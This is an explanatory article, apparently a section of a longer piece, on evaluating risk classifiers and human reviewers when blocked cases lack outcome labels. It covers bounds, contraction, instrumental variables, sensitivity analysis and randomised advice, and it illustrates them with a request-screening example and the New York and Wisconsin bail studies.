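| None | 0 to 2,000 | 540 to 6,040 |
| Higher scores mean at least as much risk, and reviewers do no worse than chance | 150 to 2,000 | 870 to 6,040 |
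| The harm rate without safeguards is at most 2.5% | 150 to 965 | 870 to 2,500 |
| Stopped requests are exactly as risky as the closest labelled ones | 150 | 870 |
| Truth, hidden from the evaluator | 200 | 2,040 |

The second row applies the assumption about scores only to requests that the classifier decides alone. The 2,000 highest-scored requests that it allowed had a harm rate of 7.5%, so at least 7.5% of the requests it blocked would have caused harm. If reviewers do no worse than chance, at least 2% of the requests they rejected would also have caused harm, because 2% of the ones they approved did. These assumptions raise the lower limits but do not change the upper limits.

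An upper limit has to come from other information. Suppose records from before the operator had a safeguard show a harm rate of at most 2.5%, and traffic has not changed since. Then there are at most 2,500 harms in total, and at most 1,960 of them are among the unlabelled requests. At least 30 of those are among the reviewers' rejections, so at most 1,930 are among the automatic blocks. The lower-scored half of the blocks contains at most half of these, or 965.

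The last assumption gives a single number for each quantity, and both numbers are wrong. Many reject-inference methods rely on a similar assumption. A narrow range is therefore not evidence that its assumptions are true, although an impossible range shows that at least one of them is false. For example, if the harm rate in the old records had been below 0.8%, the total could not have reached the lower limit of 870. All these ranges also leave out chance variation, which would widen them a little.

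### Contraction

When some human reviewers are more lenient than others, their decisions can supply some of the missing labels without random release. A request that a strict reviewer rejects might have gone to a lenient one, whose approval would have produced a label. *The Selective Labels Problem* bases a method called contraction on these differences and tests it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

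Suppose the 6,000 reviewed requests in the running example went at random to two equally large groups of reviewers.

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Approved | 2,550 | 1,950 |
| Harms among approved requests | 65 | 25 |
| Rejected, so without labels | 450 | 1,050 |

The evaluator wants to know whether the classifier would choose the additional rejections better than the strict reviewers do.

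1. Take the lenient group's 2,550 approvals, all of which have labels.
2. Rank them by the classifier's risk score.
3. Drop the 600 highest-scored requests, so that 1,950 remain, the same number that the strict group approved.
4. Count the harms among those 1,950. Suppose there are 20.
5. Compare this with the strict group's 25 harms.

The harm rate per request received is 0.67% when lenient reviewers decide first and the classifier then removes 600 requests, compared with 0.83% for the strict reviewers. Every number here comes from observed outcomes. But the difference is five harms with a standard error of about 6.7, so it could easily be due to chance. The operator would need roughly seven times as many cases to distinguish a difference of this relative size from chance.

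The method needs random assignment, or something close to it. If the lenient group worked the day shift and received safer requests, its remaining approvals would look good for that reason alone. The method also requires that lenient reviewers be no better than strict ones at using information missing from the log. If the lenient group phoned customers and so picked its 450 rejections unusually well, the phone calls would explain part of the low count of 20, and the classifier could not repeat the result on its own.

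Contraction can only remove requests from the lenient group's approvals. That group approved 85% of the requests it saw, so the evaluator can test policies that approve 85% or less but lacks some of the labels needed to test one that approves 90%. The method also cannot evaluate the laxer policy, because the classifier blocked those 2,000 requests before any reviewer saw them. An operator could route some of them to reviewers, who would approve a few and so create labels, but the operator would have to accept any harm from those approvals.

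### When differences in leniency give an exact answer

Random assignment to reviewers also narrows the worst-case bounds. Based on the lenient group's records, between 65 and 515 of its 3,000 requests would have caused harm if all had gone ahead. For the strict group, the range is 25 to 1,075. Both groups received the same mix of requests, so the true harm rate must lie in both ranges. The lenient group's range falls entirely within the strict group's, so it sets both limits, giving 130 to 1,030 harms for all 6,000 requests. Adding the two groups' ranges without comparing them would give 90 to 1,590, and the true number is 390.

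Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove that no method can do better than such bounds without further assumptions. They treat the assignment of decision-makers as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. With one more condition, the instrument gives an exact answer. For two equally large groups, the formula is

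harm rate of all requests = (lenient group's harms − strict group's harms) ÷ (lenient group's approvals − strict group's approvals)

Here it gives 40 ÷ 600, or 6.7%, which means 400 harms among the 6,000 requests. For the estimate to be correct, going to the lenient group instead of the strict one must raise a request's chance of approval by an amount unrelated to how risky the request is. The example happens to nearly meet this condition, so the estimate is very close to the truth. The chance rises by 20.5 percentage points for harmful requests and 20.0 points for harmless ones.

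The evaluator can't check this because the calculation uses the hidden labels. Lenient reviewers might well approve more borderline requests than strict reviewers do but reject just as many of the worst ones. If the 600 additional approvals had contained only 20 harms, the formula would have given a total of 200 harms instead of 390.

Chen and colleagues list three situations in which the condition holds. In the first, the log contains everything needed to predict the outcome. In the second, the unrecorded factors that affect the decision are unrelated to those that affect the outcome. In the third, every decision-maker responds to the unrecorded factors in the same way, and leniency raises or lowers the chance of approval by a fixed amount. Chen and colleagues consider the condition often implausible in practice.

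They also compared classifiers built on the exact formula with ones built on the bounds, using 10,459 home-loan applications with known repayment. They invented ten loan officers and hid the labels of applications these officers would have refused. The classifiers built on the bounds were more accurate even when the condition for an exact answer held, perhaps because the exact formula divides one uncertain estimate by another. When two reviewer groups differ little in leniency, the denominator is small, so a few chance approvals can change the answer a lot.

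### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known use of contraction, and it studies bail decisions. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. The data included 758,027 release decisions for arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released later failed to appear.

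The researchers trained a model on released defendants, using their age, current charge and criminal record, and tested it on cases not used in training. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whose predicted risk was in the top 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court. This alone doesn't prove that the judges were mistaken, because they might have thought the downsides of jail outweighed even a 56% risk of missing court.

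Contraction helps to show whether judges release high-risk defendants by mistake or because they set a high threshold for detention. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, and the researchers found no link between a judge's leniency and the recorded characteristics of defendants within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. They sorted judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the judges in the second group had ranked defendants as the model did, the additional defendants they detained would all have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third did.

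The second group's additional detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Detaining the same number of people in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1%.

Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a larger change, in which the model ranks all defendants and decides whom to release. This requires labels for people whom judges had detained, so the researchers filled them in using the outcomes of released defendants with similar records.

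| Comparison | How it handles missing labels | Fewer missed court dates, same jail rate | Fewer people jailed, same number of missed dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking all defendants | Fills them in from similar released defendants | 24.7% | 42.0% |
| Re-ranking, worst case | Assumes that everyone the most lenient judges would detain would miss court | About 14% | About 18.5% |

The worst-case estimate uses the same reasoning as the upper limit of 1,030 harms for the 6,000 reviewed requests. At each level of predicted risk, the researchers used the model's predictions for the share of defendants whom the most lenient judges would release and assumed the worst outcome for the rest. More than half of the estimated reduction in missed court dates remains, because most of it comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and those people have labels. The estimate of how many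 people could safely leave jail shrinks more because it depends more on the missing labels.

The worst-case estimate still assumes that judges are assigned nearly at random and that lenient judges are no better than others at spotting risk the data don't show. The second assumption was tested with a model trained only on defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. If those judges were better at spotting such risk, the model should have predicted too few missed court dates among the people stricter judges released, but its predictions were about right.

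### Objections to the bail study

A judge may care about more than court attendance. A model that reduces missed court dates could look better even if it releases more violent people or jails more members of minorities, a problem that Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted-payoff bias. They checked for both and found that, at the same jail rate, re-ranking defendants by their risk of missing court also cut re-arrests for violent crime by 15%. The share of the jail population who were Black or Hispanic rose slightly, from 88.9% to 90.1%, but they report that a re-ranking designed to account for race could reduce both crime and racial disparities. These checks cover the most obvious other aims but can't cover everything a judge might reasonably weigh, such as whether a defendant cares for a child.

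UChicago Crime Lab (2024) considers the related possibility that judges' choices reflect their own preferences, or information missing from the data, rather than prediction mistakes. It applies a framework by the economist Ashesh Rambachan to the same New York records. The framework looks for patterns of release that a judge who predicted accurately and pursued her own aims would not produce. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This figure is a share of judges and does not measure the size of their mistakes, so it does not support the article's claim that algorithms would be 20% more accurate. The estimate supports a weaker claim than the re-ranking estimates do, but it requires fewer assumptions about what judges want.

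The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest for practitioners, points out that the study also simplified the decision by not assessing whether a judge should set bail or how much. A judge who sets bail is also guessing what the defendant can pay. The re-ranking estimates also assume that judges would always follow the model, which Kleinberg and colleagues say only a trial could test.

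*Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* reports that New York State passed a law in April 2019 requiring judges to release defendants without bail for almost all misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, and that lawmakers later reversed parts of it. The city also adopted a new scoring tool, which its designers expected to recommend release without conditions for 87% to 91% of defendants, depending on their race. The most lenient judges in the bail study released only 82.9% of defendants, so contraction on those records could not have tested a release rate of 87% or higher, even for similar defendants.

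### How wrong would the model have to be?

When every case is decided by the same fixed threshold, no decision-maker is more lenient than the others, so there are no observed outcomes for the extra cases a laxer policy would accept. The evaluator has to predict those outcomes with a model, and the predictions may be wrong. Sensitivity analysis measures how large the error would have to be to change the choice of policy.

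Suppose the model predicts that 5% of the 2,000 requests would cause harm. The evaluator lets the true odds of harm differ from the predicted odds by up to a factor of Λ in either direction, where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. For a predicted rate p, the true rate then lies between

p ÷ (p + Λ(1 − p)) and Λp ÷ (1 − p + Λp)

| Λ | Possible harm rate | Harms the laxer policy would add |
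|---|---|---|
| 1 (the model is right) | 5% | 100 |
| 1.65 | 3.1% to 8% | 62 to 160 |
| 2 | 2.6% to 9.5% | 51 to 190 |
| 3 | 1.7% to 13.6% | 34 to 273 |
| 5 | 1.0% to 20.8% | 21 to 417 |

Suppose the operator would accept the laxer policy if at most 8% of the released requests caused harm. The model's estimate of 5% is below that limit, but the true rate would reach 8% if the actual odds of harm were 1.65 times the odds the model predicts. Anyone who recommends the policy therefore has to argue that the model's error is smaller than this. In fact the true rate is 10%, an odds ratio of 2.1, so releasing the requests would be a mistake by the operator's own standard.

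The evaluator can use the data to judge which values of Λ are realistic, though not to determine the right one. The evaluator could hide the labels of the 2,000 highest-scored allowed requests, train the model on the other 88,000, and see how well it predicts the hidden labels. If the model predicts a rate of 4% and the actual rate is 7.5%, it is off by an odds ratio of 1.9 on requests scored just above those in its training data. Evaluating the laxer policy requires the same kind of extrapolation to requests with still higher scores, so assuming an odds ratio below 1.65 would be optimistic.

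When people made the decisions, analysts more often put the limit on the decision than on the outcome. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this approach that limits how far the true odds of receiving a decision, given everything the decision-maker knew, can differ from the odds estimated from the log. Tan introduced this version in 2006, building on earlier work by Cornfield and by Rosenbaum.

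In the running example, reviewers approved 75% of requests, or odds of 3 to 1. If unrecorded information changed those odds by at most a factor of two, each approved request had a 60% to 86% chance of approval. Weighting the 90 observed harms by the inverse of those chances gives 105 to 150 harms among all 6,000 requests. The true number is 390, far outside that range. Reviewers approved only 90 of the 390 harmful requests, so the range would include the true number only if the factor were at least 10. An odds ratio that seems cautious can therefore be much too small when reviewers are good at spotting harmful requests and record little of what they learn.

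Edmonds and colleagues study services such as housing for homeless people, where a caseworker may learn in conversation how vulnerable someone is and never write it down. A risk score trained on the records then gives too little priority to people whose unrecorded circumstances got them help. Their method selects the score that performs best under the least favourable weights within the limit, excluding any that contradict the data. For example, if reviewers approved 75% of requests, the weights on approved requests must average 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33. The weighted cases must also match the recorded characteristics of the whole population.

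Users can also assume that decision-makers' additional knowledge improved their decisions on average. On public datasets with simulated hidden factors, the method reduced calibration error by up to 28.9% compared with traditional methods, but by at most 9.8% compared with the best existing robust method. The researchers were testing their own method, and nobody knows how strong the hidden factors are in real records.

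These approaches can be combined. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy have developed a general framework for evaluating predictive algorithms when labels are selective and decisions depend on unrecorded factors. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, the framework bounds performance measures under several alternative restrictions on how cases were selected. An operator could report a classifier's detection rate as one range for each restriction, so that readers who reject one restriction can still use the other ranges.

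### Randomising advice instead of release

An operator that can't randomise releases may still be able to randomise what its reviewers see. Suppose it shows reviewers the classifier's score for a random half of the 6,000 reviewed requests and hides it for the other half. The reviewers still decide every case, so nobody releases a request that a reviewer wanted to stop.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
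|---|---|---|
| Requests | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Approved | 2,250 | 2,200 |
| Approved and harmful | 45 | 30 |
| Approved and harmless | 2,205 | 2,170 |

Leaving chance aside, showing the score prevented 15 harms and led reviewers to reject 35 more harmless requests. Rejected requests have no labels, but the evaluator can infer the 35 from the approvals. Random assignment gives both halves about the same number of harmless requests, so if reviewers approved 35 fewer when they saw the score, they must have rejected 35 more. The evaluator doesn't need to know how many harmless requests reviewers rejected in total. Showing the score is worthwhile if the operator would accept at least 35 wrongful rejections to prevent 15 harms, or about 2.3 per harm.

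Ben-Michael and colleagues proved this result and applied it to the trial of bail advice mentioned in the first section, which took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide whether to release the person arrested on a signature alone or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool, uses age and nine facts about criminal history to rate the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The trial randomised which cases came with the recommendation, and the analysis covers 1,891 first arrests.

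The judge went against the recommendation in about 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so it had some influence on decisions. But the share of wrong decisions was about the same with and without it.

The tool never decided a case on its own. To compare how it would have performed if it had, Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only bounds, because there are no labels for cases where the tool recommends release and the judge demands cash bail. D'Amour shows that with one group of decisions to compare against, the width of the bounds is proportional to the share of these cases.

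Two randomised groups together give narrower bounds than either alone. Suppose the classifier on its own would allow 2,400 requests in each half of the reviewers' trial. In the half where the score was hidden, reviewers approved 2,100 of these requests, and 30 caused harm. In the half where the score was shown, they approved 2,120, and 20 caused harm. The outcomes of the requests they did not approve are unknown, so the number of harms under the classifier alone is between 30 and 330 based on the first group and between 20 and 300 based on the second. Both ranges have to hold, so the combined range is 30 to 300. Contraction would use only the more lenient group, and D'Amour points out that this gives a wider range.

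In Dane County, the bounds were narrow enough for the researchers to conclude that the tool alone would decide worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have committed no crime if released. The bounds were narrow because the tool was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed. The cases where it was harsher have outcome labels, as the stricter policy's new blocks do in the running example. A large language model that the researchers tested in the same way also did worse than the judge.

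Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these results as an illustration of their method because they analysed interim data. Requiring bail also doesn't always lead to detention, since some people pay and go home. Like doctors who see alerts for only some patients, a judge who sees scores in half of her cases might let them affect her decisions in the other half, which would make the advice look less influential than it is. The researchers included only first arrests to make it more plausible that this did not happen.

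The Wisconsin and New York studies compared different things, so the Wisconsin result does not necessarily contradict the finding that the model outperformed judges in New York. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a flexible model on hundreds of thousands of local cases and adjusted its threshold to match the judges' own release rate. The Wisconsin tool is a short checklist with a fixed formula, and the evaluation counted its harsher recommendations against it. Neither study measured what would happen if judges in New York received the flexible model's advice. In Wisconsin, a judge who saw a recommendation still decided most cases as before. The New York estimates assume full compliance, so they are probably well above what advice alone would achieve.
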